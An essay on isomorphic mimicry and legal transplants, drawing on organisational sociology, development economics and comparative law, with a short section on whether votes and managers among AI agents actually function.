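# Isomorphic mimicry and transplanted institutions as an analogy for AI agents that copy human institutions

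## Institutions, their form and their function

Development economists call it isomorphic mimicry when an organisation copies the form of a successful one in a way that hides its failure to perform the same function. A ministry, for example, may have the laws and departments of a capable state but little of the capability. People in other fields have described related failures. Lawyers study transplants, which are rules or institutions moved from the society where they developed to another. Historians study the chiefs whom colonial governments appointed over people who had previously had none. Anthropologists have argued for decades about cargo cults, the Melanesian movements that outsiders described, often unfairly, as empty imitations of Western life.

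More recently, researchers and companies have had groups of AI agents hold votes, write constitutions and work under managers, and Moltbook is a social network whose users are AI agents. Here too, a vote may settle something or may only look like a vote. To tell the difference, we need some terms, most of them from the sociology of organisations.

### A fire inspection

An institution is a set of rules and roles that structures how members of a group deal with one another. Courts, markets and votes are examples. An institution's form is what an observer can see without watching its effects: its name, offices, written rules, procedures and records. Its function is the effect it has on behaviour or outcomes, judged against a stated purpose.

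Suppose a fire inspector signs the certificate for a block of flats in his car and drives off without looking at the fire doors. The inspection has all the expected form, including an official, a checklist, a dated signature and a framed certificate in the lobby. But the tenants are only as safe as they were the day before, or slightly less safe if the certificate stops them from checking for themselves.

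No inspector has visited the block across the road. A retired electrician on the second floor tries the fire doors on her way down each morning, and nags the caretaker until he clears the bicycles out of the stairwell. She holds no office and keeps no records, so an official who counted certificates would fail her block and pass the first one. Her block has the function without a form that an outsider would recognise.

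A less obvious failure occurs when an honest inspector walks every floor and writes up twelve defects, and the landlord puts the report in a drawer. Nobody has cheated, but the building is no safer. Carrying out a procedure is therefore not the same as fulfilling its function. The inspection fulfills its function only if it leaves the building safer than it would otherwise have been, which is usually hard to establish because nobody can observe the same building both with and without the inspection. Lawyers make a related distinction between de jure, the position under the written rule, and de facto, what happens in practice. That distinction applies to the inspector in his car, but not to the report in the drawer if no rule obliged the landlord to act on it.

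### Structures that nobody uses

There are reasons to expect even honest people to produce something like the certificate signed in the car, though it looks like plain dishonesty. The classic sociological account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), starts from a puzzle about bureaucracy. The prevailing theory, which drew on Max Weber, held that formal structure (the organisation chart, the job titles, the written procedures) spread because it was the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Yet researchers kept finding organisations in which staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. If the structure often fails to coordinate the work, its spread needs some further explanation.

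Meyer and Rowan's answer is legitimacy. A modern society has ready-made ideas of what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a modern accounting system. Laws, courts, schools and public opinion back these ideas, and people take them for granted without asking how they affect the work. Meyer and Rowan call them myths. A myth in this sense may have begun as a practice that worked very well somewhere, but its acceptance no longer rests on results. An organisation that builds the approved elements into its structure avoids looking negligent and gains support, resources and a better chance of survival.

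In one of their examples, a firm needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them, because without them it risks a charge of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state. In another, it helps a firm to employ economists even if nobody reads, understands or believes their analyses, because the analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they decided prudently.

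An organisation's approved structure can conflict with its work. General rules fit particular cases badly: a curriculum that the government prescribes may not suit a school's pupils, and a bus company must run its required routes even without passengers. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organisation that refuses the ceremonial requirements loses the support that came with them. One that cuts itself off from outsiders can no longer manage its dealings with them. Openly admitting that the structure does not fit the work destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide, and promising reform amounts to much the same admission about the present structure.

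On this account, organisations instead decouple, maintaining a lasting separation between their official structure and what their members do. Managers delegate the real work to professionals and do not monitor it closely. Goals shift from results to categories, so that, in the article's phrase, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Figures on cure rates or pupils' learning disappear from view. Staff resolve practical conflicts among themselves, often against the rules, so these organisations highly value people who get along with others.

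A serious inspection would publicise the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work, and even an inspector's arrival implies that somebody doubts the staff's competence or good faith. Managers therefore keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than checking. Meyer and Rowan observe that the US federal government wanted evaluations of social programmes that state, local and private bodies had been running, but usually did not evaluate those wholly under federal control.

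Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation, one whose daily practice departs from its formal rules, is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the organisation commit themselves to making things work backstage, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do better or worse overall. A school whose official timetable bears little relation to what happens in its classrooms is decoupled, but its pupils may still be learning a great deal. Isomorphic mimicry is a narrower and worse condition, in which the function is missing and the form helps to hide its absence. A gap between the rule book and daily practice is evidence of decoupling, but it does not show whether the organisation works.

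The theory also implies that decoupling should be most common where outsiders find the product hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a factory makes, so a carmaker cannot rely on ceremony for long. They cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate. An organisation's product can also become harder to appraise over time. Meyer and Rowan write that American schools went from rather specific training under strict tests of efficiency to vaguely defined services that people judge by certification. The article supports the theory with argument and illustration but contains no data of its own. It ends by suggesting studies, such as one on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

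### Why the copies look alike

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation would want an approved structure. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983), a second classic, addresses why so many organisations end up with much the same one. Its title alludes to Weber's image of bureaucracy as a cage built by competition. DiMaggio and Powell contend that by the late twentieth century the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force behind bureaucracy. They study the organisational field, meaning the organisations that together make up a recognised area of activity, including suppliers, customers and regulators. A country's hospitals, for example, form a field with the insurers, the health ministry and the medical schools. Once a field has formed, they argue, people try to change their organisations, each for sensible reasons, and paradoxically make them more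 alike. DiMaggio and Powell call this likeness isomorphism and trace it to three pressures.

Coercive pressure on an organisation comes from other organisations it depends on. For example, a charity sets up an audit committee because its largest donor will not give money without one. The CPCRN, a network of cancer-prevention researchers, quotes a definition in its guide to the theory that includes both formal and informal pressure, so a donor's mild disapproval counts as well as a statute.

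Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because people who do not know what will work copy others who seem to have succeeded. Meiji Japan is the standard example. From the 1870s, its government modelled its navy on Britain's and its police largely on France's. *The Emulation of Western Organizational Patterns in Meiji Japan* places the country among the late developers, societies that try to follow models set by the first to industrialise. In Japan the copying worked. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) starts from the premise that Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state apparatus while Qing China failed. Whatever explains the contrast, knowing that an institution is a copy is not enough to tell whether it functions.

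Normative pressure comes from the professions. Personnel managers who took the same degree and read the same journals set up similar departments wherever they go and regard this as competence. Powell saw a small example of this when the two sociologists were young faculty members at Yale. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how colourfully dressed students rushed into the bathrooms before job interviews and came out in business clothes, adopting the look of the profession before they had worked in it.

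Later research strongly supports mimetic pressure, but the results for coercive and normative pressure are mixed. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell set out to explain similarity where it occurs and never claimed that it matters more than difference. Their article's influence nevertheless left a one-sided picture, which may lead readers to expect too much similarity. He argues that the same mechanisms can also make institutions less alike.

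The three pressures depend little on results, so a form can spread through a whole field without anyone checking whether it works. The donor can check that the committee exists without asking what it has caught. A government that copies a foreign navy can see the ranks and ships more easily than the habits that make a crew competent. The graduate brings along what the course taught. Somebody may check the results as well, and in Japan's case war tested the navy severely.

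### A function for whom?

Whether an institution works depends on whose purposes one considers, and this difficulty will come up in every case. The certificate signed in the car does not protect tenants, but it is useful to the landlord, whose insurer asks for one, and to the inspector, who collects a day's fees for an hour's driving. The unread econometric analysis helps nobody plan, but it may help a manager keep her job. Meyer and Rowan mention large defence contractors that get paid for following the agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective. Such procedures may work for the shareholders without working for the army.

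The claim that an institution does not function is incomplete without a purpose and a beneficiary. A complete claim would be that an inspection does not reduce the risk of fire for the people who live in the building, which evidence could refute. Without a stated purpose and beneficiary, two people can agree on every fact about the inspection and still disagree about whether it works.

The opposite mistake is to look for a function only after the fact. Nearly any institution that lasts does something for someone, if only for the people it employs, so an observer who works this way will always find a function and never find mimicry. Observers can avoid this by naming the purpose first, checking the institution against it, and treating any other function they find as a separate finding. The official purpose is normally the place to start because the institution's defenders chose it themselves,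 but it has no special authority beyond that. A reform that fails at its official purpose may serve another one well, sometimes one that its sponsors would rather not state, and sometimes one that the people living under it value more.

### Agents and their templates

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language-model agent ("agent" for short) is a program in which such a model chooses actions, uses tools and often keeps a memory. The surrounding software gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, such as sending a message, opening a file or casting a ballot. The model writes out a choice, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. An agent society is a set of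 several agents that interact repeatedly in a shared environment. The term does not imply that real social life is present.

A template is an existing institution that others copy. Agents get their templates from people, partly through training text, which is full of constitutions, minutes, staff handbooks and novels about small towns. If somebody sets a group of agents to run a village, the models are fairly likely to write in a mayor and a council meeting. The rest of the influence comes from whoever builds the system. A prompt, the written instruction from which an agent starts, often assigns a role by its human name (chief executive, judge, reviewer), and a tool may be called "vote" or "propose law". When agents with a voting tool hold an election, they are using a template that the builder supplied.

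AI agents can also reproduce the form of an institution with very little effort. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the building blocks for organisations lie "littered around the societal landscape", so that assembling them takes only a little energy. A government that wants a sham court still has to find a building and pay a judge, but a language model can produce a plausible court, with a docket and a dissenting opinion, in a few hundred words. The minutes of an agents' meeting, even with motions and a vote count, are therefore weak evidence that the meeting decided anything. They are not evidence against it either, since the agents may be using the vote to settle a real conflict over what to do next.

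So when AI agents vote or appoint a manager, we should ask whether anything depends on the vote or the appointment.

Suppose ten agents in a simulated town vote on a tax rate. For this to function as a vote, the ballots have to depend on something, such as what the proposal would do to the town or to the agent casting the ballot, and something has to depend on the count. Agents that approve every proposal regardless of its merits are rubber-stamping. After the count, the software may collect the new tax automatically, or it may only record the result and leave each agent to decide whether to pay. Human legislators always have to worry about whether people will obey. A programmer can remove that worry with a few lines of code, but the result can then be binding even when the agents only rubber-stamped the proposal.

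Giving one AI agent the title of manager may not improve a group's work. The manager may assign tasks that the other agents would have taken up anyway, or send instructions that they ignore. Its instructions may also change who does what without making the finished work any better.

Software is easier to experiment on than the block of flats, because an experimenter can remove one part of the system and see what changes, which is called an ablation. For example, they can run the town again without the vote, or the team without the manager. One pair of runs proves little, because agents given the same start may behave differently the next time, but the experimenter can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows. What to compare depends on what the institution is for and who benefits from it. A team's manager might not improve the code but still make the log much easier for a paying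 customer to follow.

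## Government reforms that copy the look of capable states

People who study weak states can't compare the same country with and without a new audit law, so they rely on rougher evidence, much of it about gaps between what a law requires and what officials do. The best-known theory of those gaps began with Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), who asked in *Capability Traps* how a government can spend decades on reform and barely improve at carrying out its own policies. All three have worked at the World Bank, which pays for many of the reforms they criticise.

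*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) estimates how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore. It uses ratings of state capability for 2008 and assumes that each country started at the bottom of the scale at independence, which gives the fastest average pace it could have kept since. Myanmar scored 2.5 on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), so it had gained at most 1.5 points in sixty years and would need another 300 years at that pace. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average. These estimates are sensitive to the date of independence. A country with Myanmar's score but only twenty years of independence would need 100 years, though its officials are no more capable. In a separate calculation that does not depend on independence dates, based on ratings of bureaucratic quality between 1985 and 2009, the median country had not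 improved at all.

### A snake without venom

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) gives the theory its fullest form and explains its name. The scarlet kingsnake has no venom, but it has the red, yellow and black bands of the deadly eastern coral snake, so predators that avoid the coral snake also avoid the kingsnake. A ministry's resemblance to one that works protects it in the same way. The term "isomorphic" comes from DiMaggio and Powell.

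A predator risks its life if it tests whether a snake is a venomous coral snake or a harmless mimic. Donors would take far less risk in testing whether a ministry works, so the theory of isomorphic mimicry has to explain why they seldom do.

Timing is part of the explanation. Donors usually want a government to commit to reform before they pay, and they need a visible result within a few years to justify the payment. A parliament can pass a procurement law in that time, but getting thousands of officials to award contracts honestly takes much longer and is hard for outsiders to observe. After the wars in Liberia and Afghanistan, rules for competitive bidding were among the first reforms that international organisations asked for. Governments that adopt such rules can expect new loans, progress towards debt relief and better governance scores, which may attract foreign investment.

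Incentives inside the aid agencies also encourage this copying. Staff do well if they manage large portfolios with little fuss, and a rigorous evaluation may reveal a failure that nobody can ignore. When a country is difficult and the right policy is unclear, staff are safer recommending what everybody already calls best practice.

Andrews and colleagues describe this as a chain from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. To make roads safer, for example, a government pays for a licensing office (an input), which examines drivers (an activity) and licenses only the competent ones (an output), so that fewer people die in crashes (the outcome). An evaluator can ask about inputs or outcomes, but questions about inputs, such as whether the office spent its budget or bought the recommended computers, are easier to answer and rarely embarrass anyone.

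One example is a courthouse in the Solomon Islands. After violence in the early 2000s, an international mission paid for a new jail and a courthouse that cost millions of dollars. Local workers built the courthouse from local materials and placed it to catch the sea breeze, so it needs no air conditioning. Officials used it twice in its first year. A backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates seldom visited. Most of the disputes that islanders cared about did not need a courthouse.

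### Why the ministry and its staff go along

An organisation can earn the legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan described by getting results or by resembling organisations that do, and most rely on some of both. A restaurant that relies on resemblance will probably close, but a country has only one police force and one tax office, and neither loses its budget to a better rival. If nobody regularly measures their results, they can survive more easily by adopting the approved reforms than by getting results.

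The heads of such organisations have little to gain from trying something new. If it fails, everyone will notice that they departed from the standard, and if it works, they have no agreed measure to prove it. A friend of the authors showed that an unusual classroom method raised children's reading scores, and took it to the official who ran education in that jurisdiction. The official said his job was to see that the ministry followed its existing rules, not to improve learning.

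A reform may fail even when the head of the agency is determined to carry it out. In Rajasthan, researchers and the officer in charge of the state's police agreed on several changes to test. They assigned each change to some stations and used others as a comparison. Several of the changes, including new duty schedules, were no more common in the stations assigned to make them than in the comparison stations. Because the police never adopted the new schedules, the researchers could not learn whether the schedules helped.

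People at the bottom learn to supply the paperwork. A girl sitting in a private school in rural India said that she went to the government school. "My name goes to the government school," she explained, "but I go to private school." Enrolment in the government school brought a free uniform and lunch. In Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported nearly all the factories as just under the legal limit. Many were emitting two or three times as much as reported. Others were emitting much less than reported, presumably because auditors who invented figures without visiting only needed numbers that would attract no attention and had no reason to make them flattering.

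A project can keep a good rating for years on the strength of false records. The World Bank rated a community development scheme in Kenya "Satisfactory" from 2003 until forensic auditors examined it in 2010. The scheme gave poor villagers livestock and other assets, and it required local meetings so that villagers could hold its managers to account. In seven districts, the auditors classed 84 per cent of the spending on the community component as suspected fraud or questionable. The managers had fabricated participation records, listing villagers who had neither attended the meetings nor agreed to anything.

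Andrews and colleagues call the result a capability trap. Once donors, ministers and clerks have all adapted to rewards for appearance, none of them gains by being the first to stop.

### Too much too soon

An organisation in the trap fails to improve. The theory also has a second mechanism, premature load bearing, in which reform makes an organisation worse by giving it tasks it cannot yet carry out.

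The strain on customs officers grows with the tariff. A trader has little to gain from bribing an officer at a tariff of 10 per cent but a great deal at 100 per cent, while the officer's salary stays the same. In Kenya and Pakistan, the rate that customs collected rose with the official rate until the official rate reached about 60 per cent. Above that, the collected rate stopped rising.

The authors expect overload to do worse damage than this. They compare a weak administration to an army that looks formidable on parade but becomes a mob soon after the first shots, because soldiers who think the position is lost stop defending it. Officials under too much pressure similarly abandon the rules for private arrangements, which the public comes to expect. The next reform then has to start with staff and citizens who have already seen one fail.

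International plans often require far more than a poor government can afford. Afghanistan's government had about $10 a year per citizen in its own revenue, or $105 with aid, compared with $17,554 for the United States government. Yet its national strategy called for mapping every village and starting to register land titles nationwide within a few years. An earlier land survey, begun in 1966 with American support, had covered a fifth of the arable land by 1977 without producing a single title deed. South Sudan published a 413-page development plan one month after independence. The plan ran only until 2013 but promised zero tolerance of corruption, which none of the country's neighbours had achieved.

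This evidence makes it plausible that donors ask too much, but it is harder to establish that asking too much destroys existing capability. The customs figures show a limit on what two services could enforce, but they do not show that high tariffs damaged the ability to collect low ones. The Afghan survey was slow and expensive, but a revolution ended it. A 1996 assessment for the World Bank's African governors concluded that most African countries had better capacity at independence than in 1996. Premature load bearing may have contributed to that decline, along with war, debt and falling export prices.

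### Good laws, indifferent practice

Much of the evidence for mimicry compares the rules on the books with what happens in practice. Andrews assessed public budgeting in Mozambique using a framework that donors use to grade such systems. The country scored higher than every other in Africa except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B for what was on the books and a C for practice. The budget documents were exemplary, but internal audit was deficient, and the clinics, schools and other units that spent the money sent back weak reports or none. Officials in the spending ministries complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. The gap is only one grade, though, and a C for practice means the budget system partly works.

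Uganda is a more extreme case. Global Integrity, a non-profit that rates countries' safeguards against corruption, gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100 but found an exceptionally wide gap between the laws and their application. In 2013, newspapers reported that Britain had cancelled a large loan to Uganda because of corruption.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) made the comparison across countries, using construction permits. For the World Bank's *Doing Business* survey, local experts estimated how long a typical firm would need to get a permit if it followed the law and hired no fixer. For the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, firms that had recently obtained a permit reported how long they had waited. Sixty-three countries had answers from both surveys, with more than twenty firms responding in each country.

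| Legal time for a permit | Median legal time (days) | Fastest quarter of firms waited at most | Average wait | 95 per cent of firms waited at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 days | 152 | 14 | 58 | 120 |
| 200 to 300 days | 220 | 15 | 64.5 | 165 |
| Over 300 days | 381 | 11 | 47 | 90 |

Firms waited least in the countries with the slowest legal procedures. Within a country, some firms had their permit in two weeks while others waited for months, so a firm's connections may matter more than the written rule. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that once rules become stricter than a government can enforce, the legal time and the actual time are unrelated, and firms make deals instead of following the rules.

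The table can be read in other ways. It includes only firms that eventually obtained a permit, so it would miss any small builder who faced a legal wait of more than a year and built without one or not at all. The firms also put up different kinds of buildings in different cities. The figures measure only speed, whereas permits are meant to prevent dangerous buildings, and a quick permit may follow a competent inspection or a bribe. The table is good evidence of decoupling, but on its own it cannot show that permits fail to protect anyone.

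Bertrand and colleagues (2007) measured whether driver licensing in Delhi served its function, and found that the licensing office had forms, fees and an examination but gave licences to people who could not drive. They followed people who came to apply for a licence. In the comparison group, whose members could apply however they liked, 70 per cent of those who obtained a licence had hired a tout to deal with the office. Only 12 per cent of the people who hired touts took the legally required driving test, against 94 per cent of those who did not. When the researchers gave the licence holders a driving test of their own, two-thirds of those who had used a tout failed.

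Many of the most careful studies that Andrews and colleagues cite, including the one of Delhi's licensing office, come from India, where foreign aid is small beside the government's own budget. The licensing office was not trying to impress a donor. Andrews and colleagues reply that the pressure to look modern also comes from professions and international bodies, and so reaches countries where donors have little influence. That may be right, but the Indian studies still support the claim that institutions can be hollow much better than the account of who made them that way.

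### The nurses who were exempt

Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) followed an institution as it lost its function, whereas the permit and licence studies each describe a single moment. Studies had found that between 40 and 70 per cent of health workers in Rajasthan and Karnataka were absent. In one district of Rajasthan, a non-governmental organisation began recording whether government nurses were at their posts, and the health administration promised to dock the pay of those absent most often.

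This worked very well at first, so the nurses clearly responded to the threat. After a few months, however, the local health administration began letting them claim more and more "exempt days", when an absence did not count against them. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme no longer affected attendance. The monitoring, records and penalties were still in place, but the administration had made sure that the penalties hardly ever applied.

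Monitoring itself could work. In schools that the same organisation ran, Duflo and other colleagues tested cameras that stamped each photograph with the date and time, to check that teachers had turned up. Attendance and children's learning both improved. The organisation both checked attendance and managed the teachers in these schools, but in the clinics it could only pass its records to a health administration that turned out to prefer leaving the nurses alone.

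The nurse experiment is stronger evidence than a gap between law and practice, because attendance rose and fell while the formal scheme stayed much the same. It also complicates the theory a little, because the scheme had a real effect at first, which people with the authority to grant exemptions then removed. An inspector who visited only in the second year could easily have thought the scheme was mimicry from the start.

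### Whether form can come first

Andrews and colleagues believe that success builds institutions, which do not produce success by themselves. They argue that today's rich countries developed their institutions through long conflicts in which a new tax office or school board had to prove itself against local ways of doing the same job. An organisation that skipped those conflicts lacks what they call an immune system. An office that copied its hiring rules from abroad probably will not resist a politician who wants jobs for his supporters, whereas one whose staff and public care about its work may.

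Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, objected in 2013 that an institution can adopt a form first and grow into its function later. For example, an audit office that ministers ignore still trains auditors, publishes a report every year and has a legal right to see the accounts. A later government, or an angry parliament, may start to use the auditors, reports and legal powers already in place. Meiji Japan copied its navy and police before it could have known how well they would work, and some countries left borrowed commercial law unused for decades before finding a use for it.

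Terence Wood, who had worked for New Zealand's aid programme, made a related complaint in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011). He wrote that governance ratings are too pessimistic, because health and education have improved in most of the poorest countries even where the ratings have not. Copied institutions may help a state govern well enough to make such improvements, even if they do not govern well. Andrews and colleagues accept that these improvements happened but call them the easy part of development. A village that had no school gains enormously from a building with a teacher and some textbooks. Getting the children to learn much is harder, and in their view copying does not help with that.

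The disagreement is largely about whether an empty form does harm while it is empty. If it has no effect, a government loses little by adopting it early. But it may use up reformers' time and money, or hide something that already works. In Nepal, the papers for a World Bank loan justified an irrigation project by stating that a certain valley had no irrigation. A delay allowed surveyors to go back, and they found thirty-two working systems that farmers managed themselves. The planners had overlooked these systems because no government office controlled them. Elsewhere in the country, researchers found that farmer-managed systems got more water to the farms at the far end of the channels than systems with modern headworks did.

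Krause's position needs a time limit to be of much use to a government. Without one, defenders of an audit office that has been idle for thirty years can always say it needs more time. Some borrowed institutions do eventually start working. To choose between the two views, one would need to know how many do, how long they take, and whether they started working because the form was already there.

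### Persistence, and whether the theory could be wrong

Peter Ho, who studies land and property in China, goes further than Krause. His credibility thesis is that institutions persist because they serve some function. On this view, an outsider who calls a lasting institution empty has probably missed what it does for the people who use it.

Pritchett came across an example in Indonesia, where he was checking reports for the World Bank on which households received subsidised rice during an economic crisis. Officials at every level assured him that only the households on the list were getting it. After about fifteen minutes in a village, he learned that the headman was sharing the rice among many more people, which Pritchett thought understandable and perhaps even desirable in some ways. When he asked the officials why they had kept telling him otherwise, one pointed out that he was from the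 World Bank and said, "None of you has ever wanted to know the truth before."

The eligibility list had failed at its stated purpose, but the headman's arrangement was distributing food in a way the village evidently accepted. Ho's thesis is a useful warning to a reformer who would abolish that arrangement and enforce the list. Its inference that lasting arrangements are beneficial is less convincing. Delhi's touts have lasted too, and they serve themselves, the clerks and drivers in a hurry while putting other road users at risk. State bodies can also last simply because the law forbids competition.

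Andrews and colleagues rule out the credibility thesis by definition, because they judge an organisation only by its stated objectives. They imagine a society that believes the sun will rise only if somebody turns a crank all night, and that keeps an elite staff to turn it. The staff never miss a night, yet they have no capability to raise the sun. Turning the crank may well do something else for the society, such as holding it together.

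Isomorphic mimicry may also be just a new name for failure. *Confronting capability traps* (Curtain, 2011) summarised the early papers for aid workers. A reader in Jakarta commented that people in the field already had a simpler term, the "implementation gap", for the difference between the resources an activity needs and those available. The reader noted that Australia's government had about $15,000 a year to spend per person, while Indonesia's had about $500. Poverty alone would produce many of the failures that the theory attributes to mimicry.

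The theory's limited scope makes it harder to test. Pritchett and colleagues wanted to explain how states keep failing while still taking part in reform. They wrote in 2010 that they were not proposing a theory of the structural causes of failure, which differ from country to country, so a country that failed because of a civil war or an oil boom does not contradict them. The theory also risks being circular if only the outcome determines whether a copied institution was mimicry or its members had gone through the necessary struggle. "Premature" has the same weakness if the only sign that a load came too early is that the organisation collapsed.

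Parts of the theory make risky predictions. Andrews and colleagues accept that copying works for vaccines and for stopping hyperinflation, but they expect it to fail where thousands of officials must use their own judgement with the public every day. A copied school inspectorate should therefore do worse than a copied central bank. The theory also implies that agencies with the same donors will perform differently if only some of them have their results measured. Performance does vary within countries. When researchers surveyed more than 1,000 officials in Bolivia about other public agencies, the ombudsman scored above 80 for service and the police in Santa Cruz below 30. In Yemen, staff absence ranged from 8 per cent in some clinics to 83 per cent in others. If clinics with low absence were no more likely than the rest to have anyone checking on patients' treatment, that would be strong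 evidence against the theory.

### Starting from a problem

Donors often respond to a failed programme by paying for more training. In rural Madhya Pradesh, researchers sent people to doctors to describe the symptoms of a heart attack. Of the formally trained doctors in public clinics, 58 per cent gave no aspirin, nitroglycerine, electrocardiogram or hospital referral. The same doctors completed the standard checklist less than 3 per cent of the time in the public clinics and 27 per cent of the time in their private practices. They knew more than they used in the public clinics, and more training would not have changed that.

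*Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) offers PDIA as an alternative way out of the capability trap. PDIA begins with a problem that people in the country have chosen, and they must not define it as the absence of a favourite solution. Ministers who say they lack a medium-term budget framework will solve that by adopting one, while the roads stay half built. If the problem is the half-built roads, a new framework counts as a solution only if the roads get finished.

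A team then asks repeatedly why the problem occurs, splits it into smaller causes and looks for those it has enough authority and support to act on. It tries something modest, checks the results soon afterwards, and adjusts. Meanwhile, leaders have to protect staff who depart from the usual procedure. Solutions that work should spread through networks of people who have used them, and only later become official rules. The task has been compared to travelling from St Louis to the Pacific coast in 1804, when a party had no map and had to find the way as it went, unlike a driver in 2015.

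Andrews and colleagues report that people have applied the approach in Afghanistan, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan, but caution that it is not a cure-all. These examples do not yet show that it works better than ordinary reform. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar offices to one method or the other, then measure something citizens would notice, such as how long a clinic goes without medicine. This is hard to arrange because the teams choose their own problems and may change them halfway through.

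PDIA also depends on leaders who will protect experiments, and the theory of the capability trap gives reason to think such leaders will be scarce. Wood raised a similar objection to cash on delivery, an aid scheme the authors had earlier favoured, in which donors agree on a target with a government and pay only for progress towards it. He doubted that elites in the worst-governed countries were free to respond to the money. If they were not, the neediest countries would get the least aid.

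A ministry could copy the visible forms of PDIA, too. The 2017 book includes worksheets for breaking a problem into its causes and planning the next step, and a ministry could fill them in to please a donor without fixing anything.

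## Commercial and company law copied from other countries

China adopted its first Western-style company law in 1904. Many Chinese firms called themselves "limited liability companies", which in Western law means that the owners can lose only what they have invested. Yet they remained unincorporated family businesses that raised money from relatives and relied on kinship to enforce agreements. Their use of the label looks like isomorphic mimicry, although family ties already gave them much of what a company law is supposed to provide.

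Commercial and company law offers a longer record of copying than aid-funded reforms, most of which are too recent to show what happens to a copied institution after a century. Most countries took the core of their present legal system from Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some by choice and many under colonial rule.

### The transplant effect

Lawyers group countries into legal families. In the English common law, judges make much of the law case by case, while the French, German and Scandinavian families rely mainly on statutes. In the late 1990s, the economist Rafael La Porta and three colleagues compared 49 non-socialist countries and found that common-law countries gave investors the strongest written rights. Some readers concluded that poor countries should copy the common law.

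Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, studied the same 49 countries to see whether the way a country received its law mattered more than the legal family the law came from. They reason that people must understand a law before they can use it. Even "do not steal" leaves open whether a herdsman steals by grazing too many cattle on common land. People broadly share an answer if the rule developed locally, but they may not if it came from abroad, and then they avoid the courts and have little reason to demand better ones. Judges and lawyers also find it harder to improve law built on unfamiliar concepts.

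The study classifies ten countries as origins because they developed their formal law largely at home, and the other 39 as transplants. A transplant counts as receptive if lawmakers adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice among foreign models. It also counts if the population already knew the law's basic principles, as English settlers in Australia did. Eleven transplants were receptive and 28 were unreceptive.

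Japan qualified because its lawmakers studied the alternatives. They based early drafts of their codes mainly on French law, then turned to German law for the final civil code and left room for local custom. Colombia did not qualify. Its legislators copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, which was still common in Europe. They made approval compulsory near the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed the requirement. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change.

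Berkowitz and colleagues used a score they call legality to measure how well legal institutions worked. It combines ratings from 1980 to 1995 for the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. Scores ran from 8.5 to 21.9, with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 4.3.

| Group | Countries | Written shareholder rights (average index) | Written creditor rights (average index) | Estimated difference in legality from origins |
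|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | 3.27 | 1.91 | None detected |
| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | 2.89 | 2.58 | 3.0 points lower |

The estimates in the last column hold constant the legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The shortfall for unreceptive transplants, which Berkowitz and colleagues call the transplant effect, is 70 per cent of a standard deviation. The shortfall associated with the French legal family was smaller, at 48 per cent, and legal families alone could not explain the differences between countries. With a second set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the transplant effect was 87 per cent and the French shortfall was 35 per cent.

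The three groups of countries show no statistically significant differences in the rights their statutes give shareholders and creditors, so a reader could not have told from the statutes alone which countries had working courts.

The study also estimates how much the transplant effect lowers income. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994. By these estimates, it would have been about $3,785 if Colombia's legal transplant had been receptive. Copying German law without adapting it would have raised the figure only to $2,690, and copying English law that way would not have raised it at all. The transplant effect changes income only through its effect on legality, so Berkowitz and colleagues warn reformers not to expect quick growth.

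### Seven countries

The evidence for the precise Colombia figure is thin because the sample has only 49 countries and the groups barely overlap in wealth. All but three of the 21 origins and receptive transplants (Argentina, Chile and Israel) were in the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey). The analysis depends heavily on those seven countries to separate the effect of reception from other differences between OECD members and non-members.

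Berkowitz and colleagues considered whether OECD membership is just a proxy for wealth. If so, they argued, membership should predict income even after controlling for legality. It did not in their main analysis, but it did with the 1997 and 1998 ratings, which weakens their argument. Rich countries can also afford better courts, so the link between legality and income probably exists partly because higher income improves legality.

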